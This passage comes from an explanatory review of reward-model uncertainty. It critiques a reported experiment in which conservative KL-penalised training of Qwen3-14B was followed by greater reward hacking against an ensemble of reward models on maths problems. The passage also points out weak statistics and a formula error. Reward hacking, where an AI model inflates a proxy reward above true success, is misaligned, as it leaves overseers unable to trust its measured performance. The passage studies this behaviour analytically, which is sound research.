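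(signal variance) / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the width of the interval determines the noise variance. This is the same factor that corrects for the optimizer's curse. It makes an uncertain high reward count for less, but it does the same to an uncertain low one, as a risk-neutral agent would want. (The formula divides the full width of the interval by 1.645, when a Gaussian interval is twice that many standard deviations wide. It therefore overstates the noise variance by a factor of four.)

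### When conservative training backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a policy close to a reference policy can make later reward hacking worse. Developers sometimes use this form of conservatism in the hope of avoiding unreliable reward estimates. It does not apply a risk measure to several reward functions, but the experiment also measured disagreement within an ensemble.

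Sahoo and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B on recorded human preferences with direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. They used penalty strengths of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for leaving the reference policy. They then trained each version on school maths problems, using the average of three small reward models as the reward and the share of correct answers as the true measure of success. Their measure of damage adds up how far the reward exceeded the true measure during training. It was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

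The evidence for a general effect is weak. With three settings, a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six. The experiment increased the penalties in both stages together, so it cannot separate their effects. The damage measure is also fragile, because it divides each reward by its starting value and ignores periods when the true measure is ahead. For the weakest penalty, the difference at one point reached about −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero.

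Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that a strong penalty makes a policy's responses less varied, which leads it into areas where the reward models are unreliable. But entropy, their measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three policies before the second stage. Their derivation also shows that a stronger penalty should raise entropy, which contradicts their proposition.

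The most conservative policy's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative policy's (average distances of about 0.163 and 0.175). Yet the reward models disagreed more about the most conservative policy's responses (average standard deviations of 2.09 and 1.80). Both differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume that an ensemble will agree about responses just because they resemble its training data.
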